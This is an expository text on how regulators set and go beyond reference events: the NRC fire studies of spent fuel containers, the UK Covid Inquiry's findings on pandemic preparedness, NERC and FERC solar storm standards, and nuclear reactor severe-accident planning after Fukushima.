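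For a container, analysts would start by assuming that the lid seal had failed and the release had exceeded the acceptance limit. They would calculate which combinations of temperature and duration could heat the seal enough to make it fail. Then they would add complications, such as wreckage that stops the container from cooling, and look for places on the route where these conditions could occur together.

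This search does not depend on past accidents, so it can find an event that has never happened. But it does not show how likely the event is, and it can find only failures that the analysts' model can represent. It works best alongside a study of a real fire, which keeps the assumptions realistic.

### Events that differ in kind

A larger version of the reference event is little help if the next event is of a different kind. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy had been written in 2011 for influenza. The Inquiry accepted that influenza deserved priority, but not to the effective exclusion of other diseases. It also criticised planners for concentrating on a pandemic's effects and giving too little thought to preventing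 its spread.

The planners' influenza scenario was large enough to cover Covid-19's death toll. The government's 2017 National Risk Register allowed for an influenza pandemic that killed between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the UK, although more would have died without lockdowns. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, the same register allowed for up to 100 deaths. The influenza strategy, however, had largely neglected mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, which Covid-19 called for. The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

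The fire surveys could lead to a similar mistake, because their criteria select fires that resemble the test fire. In the MacArthur Maze fire, which Bajwa and Easton describe, heat weakened the steel of an overpass, and in less than 20 minutes a section of road fell onto the burning tanker. A container there could have faced a heavy load while it was already hot. The standard tests do not cover this, because they put the drop and the puncture before the fire, and Fort and colleagues note that spent fuel containers are exempt from the crush test. A hotter or longer test fire would not have covered the falling road either.

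## Analysing a severe case step by step

The NRC modelled the falling road at the MacArthur Maze as one part of a twelve-step procedure that Fort and colleagues set out for all four fire studies. The analysts first reconstruct the fire from photographs, video and firefighters' reports (step 1), the state of the wreckage (step 2) and a computer simulation (step 3). They choose the worst plausible position for a container, once for heating (step 4) and again for any structural damage (step 5). They then calculate how the container heats up (step 6), what an impact would do to it (step 7) and whether its shielding still works (step 8).

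The last four steps deal with the escape of radioactive material. The analysts check whether the seals and lid still hold (step 9) and whether the fuel rods could fail (step 10). If the rods get hot enough that they might fail, the analysts calculate more precisely when they would burst (step 11). They then estimate how much material would escape (step 12). Most of these calculations start from the results of earlier ones, so a mistake about the fire would affect nearly everything that follows. The MacArthur Maze study is the only one of the four studies that needed all twelve steps.

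### Reconstructing the fire

Early on 29 April 2007, a tanker carrying about 32,600 litres of petrol overturned and caught fire on the lower level of an interchange in Oakland. A camera at a nearby wastewater plant recorded almost the whole fire. A span of the road above began to sag after about 10 minutes and fell after about 17. One end of a second span then sank slowly, coming to rest at about 37 minutes and smothering much of the fire. The rest of the fire burned intensely until about 102 minutes and had shrunk to a small glowing spot by 108.

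The video showed the fire's duration and size, but not its temperature, so the analysts examined the steel and the remains of the truck. They estimated that girders deep inside the fire had reached 800 to 900°C and that the hottest steel had reached about 1,000°C. Parts of the aluminium tank had not melted, so temperatures must have varied widely from place to place. A simulation with the Fire Dynamics Simulator, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supported a flame temperature of 1,100°C for the first 17 minutes.

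The analysts simplified this history into two phases and made both harsher than the evidence required. They kept the flames at 1,100°C for the full 37 minutes, although the first span had put out part of the fire by then. For the remaining 71 minutes they assumed 900°C flames all round the container, even though the fire was by then too small to surround it. A perfect emitter following this schedule would radiate almost seven times as much heat as one held at 800°C for the regulatory half-hour.

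### Placing the container

The analysts chose the GA-4, a truck container that holds four fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods). It would have received the most heat near the middle of the pool that was still burning after the collapse, but neither span could have hit it there. A span would have hit it hardest only if it lay near the edge of the original pool or outside it.

They used both positions. They calculated the container's temperatures as if it lay in the middle of the fire, then dropped the road onto a container at those temperatures. They then enclosed the container in a concrete "tunnel" to represent the fallen road, so that it cooled slowly.

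Each position is plausible, but no container could have been in both. Combining them is useful if the container survives, because it should then also survive either half of the event alone. If the container had failed, the result would have been much less useful, because the analysts would have had to work out whether the failure came from a weak container or from the impossible combination.

### Heating and damage

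Spent fuel consists of pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, which hold in most of the radioactive material. At the start of the fire, the hottest cladding in the model was 145°C. By 37 minutes it was close to 570°C, the NRC's short-term limit for accidents. It eventually peaked at 753°C in a model built with COBRA-SFS, a program written for spent fuel containers, and at 779°C in one built with ANSYS, a general engineering program.

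Gas pressure inside a rod strains the cladding while heat weakens it, and at some temperature the cladding bursts. The analysts estimated that temperature with FRAPTRAN, a program for fuel behaviour in reactor accidents, and got 592°C. Another program, DATING, which models creep (the slow stretching of hot metal under load), gave 665°C. The hottest rods would pass both temperatures before the fire ended and stay above them for more than ten hours. About four hours after the fire began, every rod in the COBRA-SFS model was above 665°C somewhere along its length. The analysts therefore assumed that all the rods had ruptured, which was close to what their models predicted.

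In the model, the falling road span left the container's walls largely undamaged, because it fell only a short distance and hit less hard than the nine-metre drop that every container must survive. For this event at least, a container strong enough to pass the drop test could also withstand the impact when it was already hot.

The shielding would also remain adequate. The fire would boil away the neutron-absorbing water mixture in the GA-4's outer jacket, but designers generally ensure that containers meet the accident radiation limits without it. In the NAC LWT, the smaller truck container in the Baltimore and Caldecott studies, some or all of the lead shielding would melt. The analysts found that radiation would stay within the limits as long as nothing punctured the steel around the lead.

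### Parts that the analysts assumed had failed

The GA-4's lid has synthetic rubber seals with a short-term design limit of 427°C for six minutes. The areas around the seals kept getting hotter for more than four hours after the fire and reached about 621°C. The analysts assumed that the seals had vanished, leaving the metal lid against the metal body. In the other studies, they similarly counted a seal as failed if it exceeded its rated temperature, even briefly.

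The NRC and NIST had tested seals in a small steel vessel inside a furnace, and the results show why the analysts were so strict. Many seals can outlast their ratings, but not reliably enough to count on. Metal seals leaked in three of six nine-hour tests at about 800°C. A rubber seal of the GA-4's type failed within three hours at 450°C, although gas escaped much more slowly than it would have with no seal. Pressure dropped measurably in only one of 18 eight-hour tests of various rubber and plastic seals at 316°C.

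The rule probably overestimates the damage at Newhall Pass, where the lid seal stayed below 316°C in six of the ten cases the analysts modelled.

The study's release estimate does not count any protection from the container's seals. It relies heavily on the bolts, which a detailed calculation showed would keep pressing the lid against the body throughout the fire and the cooling.

### From a leak to the acceptance limit

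With the seals gone and the lid still clamped, gas could escape only through the tiny gaps left by roughness in the two metal surfaces. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that there is little information about such leaks. The analysts treated the joint like a crack in a solid, where the flow is proportional to Δp × h³, with Δp the pressure difference between inside and outside and h the width of the gap. They inferred h from published measurements of how well heat crosses between two metal surfaces pressed together, since that also depends on how closely the surfaces touch. In their model, the gap was widest when the seals failed and then closed as the bolts cooled and tightened, so the leak lasted less than three hours.

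The analysts next estimated how much radioactive material the escaping gas would carry. They used the NRC's standard fractions for how much material ruptured rods release, and assumed that no particles settled inside the container or got stuck in the gap. They calculated a release of 21 curies for one type of fuel and 24.5 curies for another.

To pass the regulatory tests, a container must release less than one A2 quantity in a week. The number of curies in an A2 depends on how hazardous the material is, and for cobalt-60 it is 11. An A2 is meant to be small enough that it would not be expected to put emergency crews in significant danger even if all of it escaped. For a mixture, analysts divide the amount of each substance released by that substance's A2 and add the results. The 21 curies came to 0.24 of an A2, while the 24.5 curies came to 0.17 because that mixture was less hazardous.

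The estimated release is 0.24 of the limit, so it could be four times as large and still meet the limit. Because the flow depends on the cube of the gap's width, a gap about 1.6 times as wide would use up that margin. The true figure would be somewhat higher than 1.6, because a faster leak would also lower the pressure sooner. Some particles would certainly settle or block the gap, which might reduce the release a great deal. The estimate is therefore probably too high, but it is most sensitive to the gap's width, which is also its least certain input.

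### How the four fires compare

The table gives the analysts' results for each container. In the release column, "deposit" means the residue that builds up on the outside of fuel rods in a reactor and can flake off even if the rods stay intact.

| Fire and container | Fire in the model | Peak cladding temperature | Seals above rated temperature | Fuel rods | Estimated release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
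| Baltimore, TN-68 (rail) | About 7 hours, up to 1,070°C at the container | 452°C, after 40 hours | Yes | Intact | Under 1 A2, deposit only |
| Baltimore, HI-STAR 100 (rail) | Same | 499°C, after 35 hours | No | Intact | None |
| Baltimore, NAC LWT (truck or rail) | Same | 539°C, after 10 hours | Yes | Intact | Under 1 A2, deposit only |
| Caldecott, NAC LWT | 40 minutes, tunnel ceiling up to 935°C | 284°C, after 8 hours | Some | Intact | 0.001 A2, deposit only |
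| MacArthur Maze, GA-4 (truck) | 37 minutes at 1,100°C, then 71 at 900°C | 753°C or 779°C, depending on the program | Yes | Analysts assumed that all ruptured | 0.24 A2 |
| Newhall Pass, GA-4 | 36 to 78 minutes at the container, peaks of 854 to 1,088°C | 367 to 534°C with COBRA-SFS, 464 to 659°C with ANSYS | Yes | Analysts assumed that all ruptured | Less than at the Maze |

Baltimore was the longest of these fires. In the well-ventilated version, the analysts set the fire at 500 megawatts, ten times their estimate for the actual fire, and left the containers in the hot tunnel for almost two weeks. Even so, *Spent Fuel Transportation Package Response to the Baltimore Tunnel Fire Scenario* (Adkins, Cuta and colleagues, 2009) concluded that the two rail containers would suffer only minor damage to their outer parts, mainly because such heavy objects warm up slowly. The HI-STAR 100 would release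 nothing, because its fuel sits inside a second, welded canister.

The most convincing result is for Caldecott, because it hardly depends on the leak model. The deposit on a typical assembly of the kind studied contains about 1.73 curies, nearly all cobalt-60. If all the deposit on the NAC LWT's single assembly flaked off and escaped, the release would be only 0.16 of an A2. This argument holds as long as the rods stay intact, and at 284°C they were far from bursting.

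The rods in the same container came much closer to bursting at Baltimore. An older estimate put their bursting temperature at about 750°C, so a peak of 539°C seemed to leave a wide margin. The later studies put it at 592°C for the Maze and 559°C for Newhall Pass, and the lower figure would leave a margin of only 20°C. Fort and colleagues therefore recommended re-examining the NAC LWT. A recalculation in August 2016 again found that its rods should survive, but the episode shows that a later study can weaken an earlier one without new information about the fire.

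### Flame temperature, duration and trapped heat

Fort and colleagues conclude that the main cause of a potential release is the difficulty of getting decay heat out of the container during and after the fire, "not the fire itself". Decay heat is the heat that spent fuel keeps producing as its radioactive material breaks down. It normally passes out through the container's walls, but it cannot do so while the walls are hotter than the fuel.

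The Newhall Pass study gives the clearest evidence that peak flame temperature matters less than one might expect. Because nobody knew exactly how the fire had spread from truck to truck, the analysts modelled several possibilities. The results below are for a container at the hottest place in the tunnel.

| Assumption about the fire | Peak flame temperature | Fire at the container | Fire in the whole tunnel | Fuel, ANSYS | Cladding, COBRA-SFS |
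|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 938°C | 65 minutes | 5.1 hours | 583°C | 472°C |
| Moderate spread | 930°C | 67 minutes | 3.0 hours | 544°C | 436°C |
| Fast spread | 909°C | 62 minutes | 2.0 hours | 494°C | 395°C |
| Slow spread, trucks burn twice as fast | 1,088°C | 43 minutes | 4.7 hours | 579°C | 456°C |
| Slow spread, based on actual cargo | 1,016°C | 78 minutes | 4.5 hours | 659°C | 534°C |

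When the trucks burned twice as fast, the flames were 150°C hotter but the fuel ended up slightly cooler, because the fire at the container was shorter. In the first three rows, the fires at the container are nearly alike, but the fuel became about 90°C hotter in ANSYS when the tunnel fire lasted five hours instead of two. A longer tunnel fire warms the container before the flames reach it.

So duration and surroundings matter more than peak temperature. The claim about decay heat fits some of the fires better than others. It fits Caldecott well, because the cladding there warmed by less than 3°C during the 40-minute fire and warmed mostly afterwards, while the fuel's own heat could not escape. It also partly fits the heavy rail containers at Baltimore. The fuel in the TN-68 produces about 21 kilowatts, which over 40 hours is roughly enough to warm the whole container by 50°C.

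For the Maze, however, simple arithmetic suggests that nearly all the heat that burst the rods came from the fire. The GA-4's four assemblies produce about 2.5 kilowatts of decay heat and weigh up to three tonnes. Warming a kilogram of fuel by 1°C takes about 0.3 kilojoules, so if all the decay heat stayed in the fuel, the fuel would warm by about 10°C an hour. That is less than 20°C over the 108 minutes of the fire, during which the cladding warmed by about 600°C. After the fire, decay heat and the concrete cover helped keep the fuel hot for many hours.

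At the Maze, shipping older and cooler fuel would have helped only a little, because decay heat was not the main problem. Putting the fire out sooner would have helped much more.

On either account, the severe cases revealed a danger that the regulatory test does not emphasise. Although the test bans artificial cooling, the container cools in open air, without hot tunnel walls around it or a road on top. It also starts the test at its normal temperature, rather than after hours in a burning tunnel. A designer who thinks only about the test has good reason to keep heat out for half an hour, but much less reason to consider how heat will escape from a buried container.

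### How far to trust the models

The analysts relied on published comparisons with experiments, which are better for some programs than for others, rather than validating the programs independently for these studies. NIST had simulated two tunnel fire tests, of 20 and 50 megawatts, and matched the measured temperatures to within 56°C. The Baltimore scenario was ten times as powerful as the larger test. Researchers had checked COBRA-SFS against measurements from containers loaded with real spent fuel. Fort and colleagues reported that nobody had published a systematic comparison of that kind for ANSYS, although the industry uses the program widely.

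The two programs agreed fairly well on the Maze, but for Newhall Pass ANSYS gave temperatures about 95 to 125°C higher than COBRA-SFS. FRAPTRAN predicted that rods would burst in three of the ten cases with the ANSYS temperatures and in none with the COBRA-SFS temperatures, which Fort and colleagues consider more realistic. Even with the COBRA-SFS temperatures, the cladding would swell in the worst case. DATING predicted no failures at all, but the hottest case in ANSYS was only 6°C below its rupture temperature from the Maze.

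The analysts sensibly handled this disagreement by assuming that every rod had failed. That assumption also resolves a second problem, that FRAPTRAN and DATING were both applied beyond the data they were based on. FRAPTRAN, for example, was developed for reactor accidents, in which fuel heats up much faster. An error in the bursting temperature would have little effect on the estimated release for the Maze and Newhall Pass, but it would matter more for the NAC LWT at Baltimore, where the result depends on the rods staying intact. It is somewhat reassuring that the analysts modelled that container with ANSYS, which gave the higher temperatures at Newhall Pass.

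Shortening the fire in the Baltimore scenario from 150 hours to seven was reasonable, since later work indicated that the real fire lasted between three and 12 hours. But the NAC LWT's cladding reached 539°C after a seven-hour fire, and a much longer fire at the same temperatures would very probably have burst the rods. The favourable result for that container therefore depends on the estimate of how long such a fire could last.

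### Nevada's objections and the NRC's replies

In January 2016 the NRC published a draft of the report by Fort and colleagues for comment. Robert Halstead commented on behalf of Nevada, which would have received the spent fuel at the proposed Yucca Mountain repository. His comments covered much more than the choice of the GA-4.

Halstead listed 19 container designs that the NRC had approved or was reviewing, two of them confidential naval designs. For each of the other 17, he asked why the NRC had or had not studied it. The agency explained why it chose the four it studied, mainly citing whether they could travel by road or rail and how much fuel they held. It gave no reasons for leaving out the other 13. Halstead had also said that the studies of all three road fires used the GA-4, but the NRC correctly pointed out that the Caldecott study used the NAC LWT.

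He argued that the studies had missed hotter fires, such as the 1984 fire in Britain's Summit Tunnel, which he said reached 1,530°C. The NRC gave the same reply as it did about Lac-Mégantic. It could have given a stronger one from its own results, because little can be concluded from a peak of 1,530°C without knowing how long the fire lasted and how hot it was where a container might have been.

The Association of American Railroads, which represents the railway industry, also wanted newer accidents included. It cited a 2013 collision and fire at Casselton, North Dakota, as proof that a train could be endangered by another train derailing beside it. The NRC said it "notes the information".

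Halstead also asked how the new findings fitted with a 2008 environmental study of Yucca Mountain by the US Department of Energy, which the NRC's staff had adopted. That study put the probability of a severe accident in which fire engulfed a container at about five in a million per year. It estimated that such an accident would eventually cause 9.4 cancer deaths in an urban area and cost between $300,000 and $10 billion to clean up. The NRC answered that its report had no direct implications for the older study. The two could be consistent, since they may describe accidents of different severity, but the NRC did not explain how.

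The NRC was less convincing when it answered several Californian residents, who objected that the HI-STAR 100 was not approved for high-burnup fuel. This fuel has spent longer producing power in a reactor, and the residents said it made up most of the fuel in storage. The NRC replied that the Baltimore study had assumed that all the fuel rods failed. But Adkins and colleagues concluded that none of the containers would get hot enough to rupture the cladding, and that only surface deposits could escape. The agency may have been thinking of its earlier edition of the study, *Spent Fuel Transportation Package Response to the Baltimore Tunnel Fire Scenario* (2006), which has a section on containers carrying fuel that has already failed.

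The sharpest disagreement was about testing. Halstead wrote that, as of 2016, nobody had done a full-scale test of any spent fuel container then used in the United States in either the regulatory fire or a worse one. He added that none of the four designs in the studies had undergone any of the standard accident tests at full scale. In 2005 the NRC's commissioners had approved a demonstration in which a speeding locomotive would hit a container on a railcar, followed by a 30-minute fire. Halstead asked why the draft discussed neither that plan nor the National Academies committee's endorsement of full-scale tests.

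The NRC answered both questions by saying that the report summarised published analyses and did not address full-scale testing. That answer does not settle whether the agency should do the tests. Gene Nelson of Californians for Green Nuclear Power, who supported the draft, pointed to a 1978 film of full-scale tests at Sandia Laboratories, including a crash followed by 90 minutes in burning jet fuel. If Halstead was right about the four designs, the film must show other containers.

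A full-scale test would be a valuable check on the heating calculations, but the one planned in 2005 would have left much of the present uncertainty unresolved. Its fire would have lasted only as long as the regulatory fire, less than a third as long as the Maze fire. The seals might well have survived, in which case the test would not have shown how fast gas leaks past a bolted lid after they burn away. A laboratory could measure that leak rate by heating just a lid, its bolts and the top of a container to the temperatures that the analysts predicted for the Maze.

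## Deciding what a severe-case result requires

All four container fire studies estimated releases below the acceptance limit. The NRC kept its half-hour fire test, but the railways changed how they run trains after the Baltimore fire. The bodies that oversee the North American power grid responded to a worse threat by adding a second, harsher solar storm to their standard. Nuclear regulators mostly kept the design basis for existing reactors and required extra equipment for accidents beyond it.

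### Changing the operating rules

The railways' passing rule comes from OT-55, a circular of recommended practices from the Association of American Railroads. If a train carrying spent fuel is due to meet a train with loaded tank cars of flammable liquid or gas in a two-track tunnel, one waits outside until the other has come through.

The rule lowers the chance that a container will be nearby when a tunnel fire starts. It only requires a dispatcher to hold one train for a while on the few routes with such a tunnel. A harsher fire test would have affected every new container, and that would have been hard to justify when the Baltimore study predicted so little release.

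The rule deals with only part of the Baltimore scenario, though. The Howard Street tunnel has a single track, so two trains could not have passed each other there. The danger was that a container might travel on the same train as the leaking tank car, with a buffer car between them. A dedicated train, which carries only spent fuel, would remove that danger. In 2005 the US Department of Energy said it would normally use dedicated trains for shipments to Yucca Mountain, but this policy covered only its own shipments.

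Operating rules also work only if people follow them, and the dispatcher has to know what both trains are carrying. The railways can also revise their own circular. The NRC relies on another body's rule when it treats long tunnel fires involving spent fuel as extremely unlikely. An agency in this position should record that it relies on the rule, so that it knows to review its own test if the rule changes.

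Separation works best where someone controls the entrance. After the 1982 fire in the Caldecott tunnel, California limited tankers with flammable cargo to a short period before dawn. Doing the same would be much harder at an open interchange such as the MacArthur Maze, where tankers come and go all day.

### Adding a second solar storm

In a solar storm, charged particles from the sun disturb the earth's magnetic field. The changing magnetic field creates an electric field along the ground, measured in volts per kilometre (V/km), which pushes currents through long transmission lines and into transformers. These currents can overheat transformers and also make them draw more reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage. If many transformers draw more at once, the voltage can collapse across a region. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec.

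The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order changes. In 2013 FERC told NERC to start with operating procedures for solar storms, much like the railways' response, and then to write a standard requiring operators to assess their networks against a benchmark storm. FERC said the resulting plans had to go beyond procedures and training and consider ways to protect equipment, such as blocking the currents (FERC, *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, 2016).

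NERC defined the benchmark as a storm expected about once in 100 years. According to FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), NERC used data from 39 magnetic stations in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013 and averaged the electric field over squares about 500 km on a side. The resulting peak was 8 V/km at 60° geomagnetic latitude, which is measured relative to the earth's magnetic poles. This figure assumes ground like Quebec's, which conducts electricity poorly and so allows strong fields.

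Averaging the field over a wide area makes sense for regional voltage collapse, which depends on the total reactive power that all the transformers draw, but it makes less sense for a single transformer, which could overheat under a local peak even if the average field is moderate. In September 2016, FERC approved the standard, TPL-007-1, in Order 830, but told NERC to stop basing the storm's definition on averages alone. FERC was concerned that this use of averaging was new and that little research had examined how large an area to average over.

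### From 17 volts per kilometre to 12

NERC's drafting team looked at four local peaks recorded in Denmark, Greenland, Svalbard and Alaska during storms in 1989, 2003 and 2015. Each lasted about two to five minutes. NERC's *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017) estimates that such a peak covers a band about 100 km north to south and 500 km east to west, but calls these dimensions reasonable rather than definitive.

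The team first considered a peak of 17 V/km. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2013-03 Geomagnetic Disturbance Mitigation Standard Drafting Team Meeting* (2017) describes this as the once-in-100-years value for individual stations. The attached draft also justified it by noting that local peaks were roughly twice as strong as the surrounding field. Regis Binder of FERC warned that if the number came from a 2015 Los Alamos National Laboratory analysis, the data had not accounted for geomagnetic latitude. Team member Antti Pulkkinen of NASA replied that it came from statistical analysis and that the supporting calculations would follow.

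By October the figure was 12 V/km. NERC had estimated the 100-year peak in four ways, using 23 years of daily maxima from individual stations.

| Data and method | Central estimate (V/km) | 95% range (V/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in each year | 6.9 | 5.2 to 11.4 |
| Highest value in each year, allowing for the 11-year solar cycle | 7.1 | 5.5 to 18 |
| All 143 separate peaks above 2 V/km | 6.9 | 5.4 to 11.9 |
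| The same 143 peaks, allowing for the solar cycle | 7.0 | 5.5 to 11.7 |

NERC preferred the last two methods because they use more of the data, and chose 12 V/km, the top of their ranges. That is cautious compared with the central estimates, which are all about 7 V/km, but less cautious than it looks because it extrapolates from 23 years of data to a 100-year event. The second method, which NERC had reasons to set aside, would allow values as high as 18 V/km. The final paper does not mention 17 V/km or explain why the team dropped it.

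### A worked example

To apply either storm to a particular place, a planner adjusts the peak field for latitude and ground conductivity. NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, the text of the current standard, gives these formulas:

- Benchmark event: E = 8 × α × β_b
- Supplemental event: E = 12 × α × β_s

E is the local peak field in V/km. The latitude factor α is 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees, with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. The ground factors β_b and β_s come from a table of regions.

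For a network at 54° in New England, the formula gives α = 0.001 × e^(6.21) = 0.498, which the standard's table rounds to 0.5. For New England's ground (NE1 in the standard), β_b is 0.81 and β_s is 0.77. They differ because the added local peak contains faster changes in the magnetic field, and the ground responds differently to those. The benchmark field is 8 × 0.5 × 0.81 = 3.2 V/km, and the supplemental field is 12 × 0.5 × 0.77 = 4.6 V/km. With the same factors as the supplemental field, the draft's 17 V/km would have given 6.5 V/km.

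The table below varies the latitude and the ground. The Piedmont, a region east of the Appalachian mountains, has the ground (PT1) with the highest factors in the standard. The Piedmont lies south of 54°, so its row only shows how its ground would change the New England result.

| Latitude and ground | α | β_b | β_s | Benchmark (V/km) | Supplemental (V/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, Quebec | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
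| 54°, New England | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 54°, with Piedmont ground | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 45°, with New England ground | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A mistake about the ground can matter as much as the choice of storm. The benchmark storm produces about the same field with Piedmont ground as the supplemental storm does with New England ground. NERC's ground factors are averages for large regions, and it prefers operators to use more detailed ground models if they have sound ones. The latitude table is also coarse. At 45° it gives 0.2 where the formula gives 0.18, and at 50° it gives 0.3 where the formula gives 0.31.

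The benchmark storm produces about 650 volts along a 200 km line at 54° in New England if the field points along the line. The supplemental storm produces about 920 volts if its local peak covers the whole line, which is plausible for an east–west line. A north–south line would extend beyond a local peak confined to a band 100 km wide. If the peak covered half the line and the benchmark field covered the rest, the total would be about 790 volts. The standard lets planners apply the peak to their whole area or to only part of it.

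### The dispute over corrective plans

NERC put the supplemental storm into the next version of the standard, TPL-007-2. Operators had to assess the storm's effects but did not have to fix the problems they found. If the assessment predicted cascading, in which one failure sets off others, they only had to evaluate possible remedies. For the benchmark storm, an operator whose network did not meet the requirements had to write and carry out a corrective plan.

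According to NERC's notes of the March 2017 meeting, Ralph Painter of Tampa Electric said that the drafting team needed to explain clearly why the supplemental assessment did not require corrective plans. The team also agreed that it might need to revise draft wording that readers could take to imply a duty to act.

In Order 851, issued in November 2018, FERC approved TPL-007-2 but told NERC to require corrective plans for the supplemental storm too. NERC, the industry's trade associations and several grid operators and power companies had opposed this, arguing that data on local peaks were limited and that planners had little experience with software for modelling them. The trade associations and companies added that these events were improbable and unlikely to affect a wide area, so the costs might exceed the benefits. NERC expected fixes for the benchmark storm to provide much of the protection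 anyway, and wanted to finish a research programme before deciding on further measures.

FERC accepted that fixes for one storm might help with the other, but it wanted operators to address any remaining weaknesses. Under NERC's version, an operator could conclude that a fix was necessary without being required to make it. FERC also noted that the relevant research was due to finish before the revised standard. It was not surprised that planners had rarely used the software, since no rule had required them to model local peaks.

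FERC's best argument was that NERC was inconsistent. NERC had said that the size of a local peak was too uncertain to justify corrective plans, but the benchmark required such plans even though the 500 km squares behind it were also a subjective choice. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, supported FERC on more practical grounds, saying that it did not consider it cost-effective to identify weaknesses without fixing them.

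FERC's reasoning about cost was weaker. FERC relied on NERC's acknowledgement that local effects could be severe, and did not compare the cost of corrective plans with the damage they might prevent.

NERC also warned that many operators would take the simplest approach and apply the local peak everywhere, so the supplemental storm would in practice replace the benchmark. FERC correctly replied that the standard does not require this, but NERC's warning was reasonable. Across the ground types in the standard, the supplemental field is 27% to 57% stronger than the benchmark field, so a network that passes with the peak applied everywhere would usually pass the benchmark too.

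The benchmark still has slightly stricter conditions. Under both storms, the network must avoid voltage collapse, cascading failures and uncontrolled splitting into separate islands. Operators may disconnect customers to prevent these outcomes, but the instruction to minimize disconnections applies only to the benchmark. A transformer needs a heating study if it would receive at least 75 amperes per phase in the benchmark storm, or 85 in the supplemental storm. A standard can reasonably accept more disruption in a harsher event, as long as it does so openly.

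FERC approved the current version, TPL-007-4, on 19 March 2020. An operator whose network falls short under either storm has one year to write a corrective plan. It then has two years to make changes that need no hardware and four years to make those that do. Under TPL-007-2, operators could extend these deadlines themselves when events beyond their control caused a delay. They must now apply for an extension, because FERC wanted regulators to catch unjustified delays before they happened.

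Archer's *TPL-007-4* (2024), a consultancy note, reports that the requirements for corrective plans took effect on 1 January 2024. An operator that finished its plan that day would have until January 2028 to install hardware, more than 11 years after Order 830. Archer also reported in July 2024 that none of its clients had yet been audited under the standard. Huey's *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* reports that enforcement bodies then made the standard a focus for 2025.

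A FERC (2026) notice with a comment deadline of 29 June still listed TPL-007-4 as the current version. RTO Insider's *TPL-007* reports that NERC asked FERC to reject a request for mandatory studies of solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, arguing that its existing standards were sufficient.

### Severe accidents at nuclear reactors

A reactor's design basis includes a set of accidents that its safety systems must handle. In the best-known example, the largest pipe carrying cooling water suddenly breaks and one piece of safety equipment fails. In American reactors, the emergency cooling must keep the fuel cladding below 1,204°C, among other limits. For many years regulators considered accidents that melted the core too unlikely to include in the design basis.

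The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive attempt to calculate how likely these accidents were. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work for the NRC. His team worked out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors could melt a core, and estimated that this would happen about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break, the best-known reference accident. A reactor could therefore perform well against that accident while most of its risk came from others.

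In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. It also thought the NRC was paying too little attention to small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. WASH-1400 had not predicted that particular accident, but it had drawn attention to accidents of that type.

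The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150 (1990), estimated the risks at five plants as ranges rather than single numbers. It found that station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, contributed heavily to the risk at several of them. The NRC had already adopted a rule in 1988 requiring each plant to cope with a blackout for a set time, commonly four or eight hours. The rule added protection beyond the original design basis, but it also set a new reference that a longer blackout could exceed.

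The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (SOARCA) studied a few accidents at two of the same plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, in much more detail. The main report, published in 2012, concluded that radioactive releases would generally be smaller than older studies had assumed and start later, giving people more time to leave. The analysts modelled accidents with and without the use of emergency equipment, so the results also showed how much the equipment could help. They mostly limited the study to groups of accidents expected at least once in a million reactor-years, with a lower frequency cut-off for accidents that would bypass the containment building. Readers can see from the stated cut-offs that the study left out rarer accidents, and its reassuring results do not extend to them.

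### Fukushima and the added layer of equipment

The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached roughly 14 to 15 metres on the site. The ground around the four oldest reactors was only 10 metres above sea level. The flood disabled their emergency generators and much of their electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

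Flood damage can increase very suddenly with water height, which engineers call a cliff edge. An eight-metre tsunami would have threatened the seawater pumps near the shore but probably left the reactor buildings dry. Water well above 10 metres could disable main and backup equipment together. A single air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and supplied power to the two newer reactors, which avoided meltdowns.

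A high enough reference could have prevented the disaster. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. However, choosing high ground before construction is much easier than raising an existing plant.

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. In 2019 it made most of these requirements permanent in a rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Under the rule, operators must assume that a natural event has cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. They must have plans, equipment and trained staff to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pool cool and to protect the containment building. They begin with equipment already installed, then connect portable pumps and generators, and can call for more equipment from two national depots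 in Memphis and Phoenix.

With this approach, nobody has to predict the size or cause of the event. The same portable generator can help after a flood, an earthquake or an ice storm. It also costs much less than rebuilding a plant to withstand a higher flood. But the equipment has to survive the event, and staff have to move and connect it in very difficult conditions.

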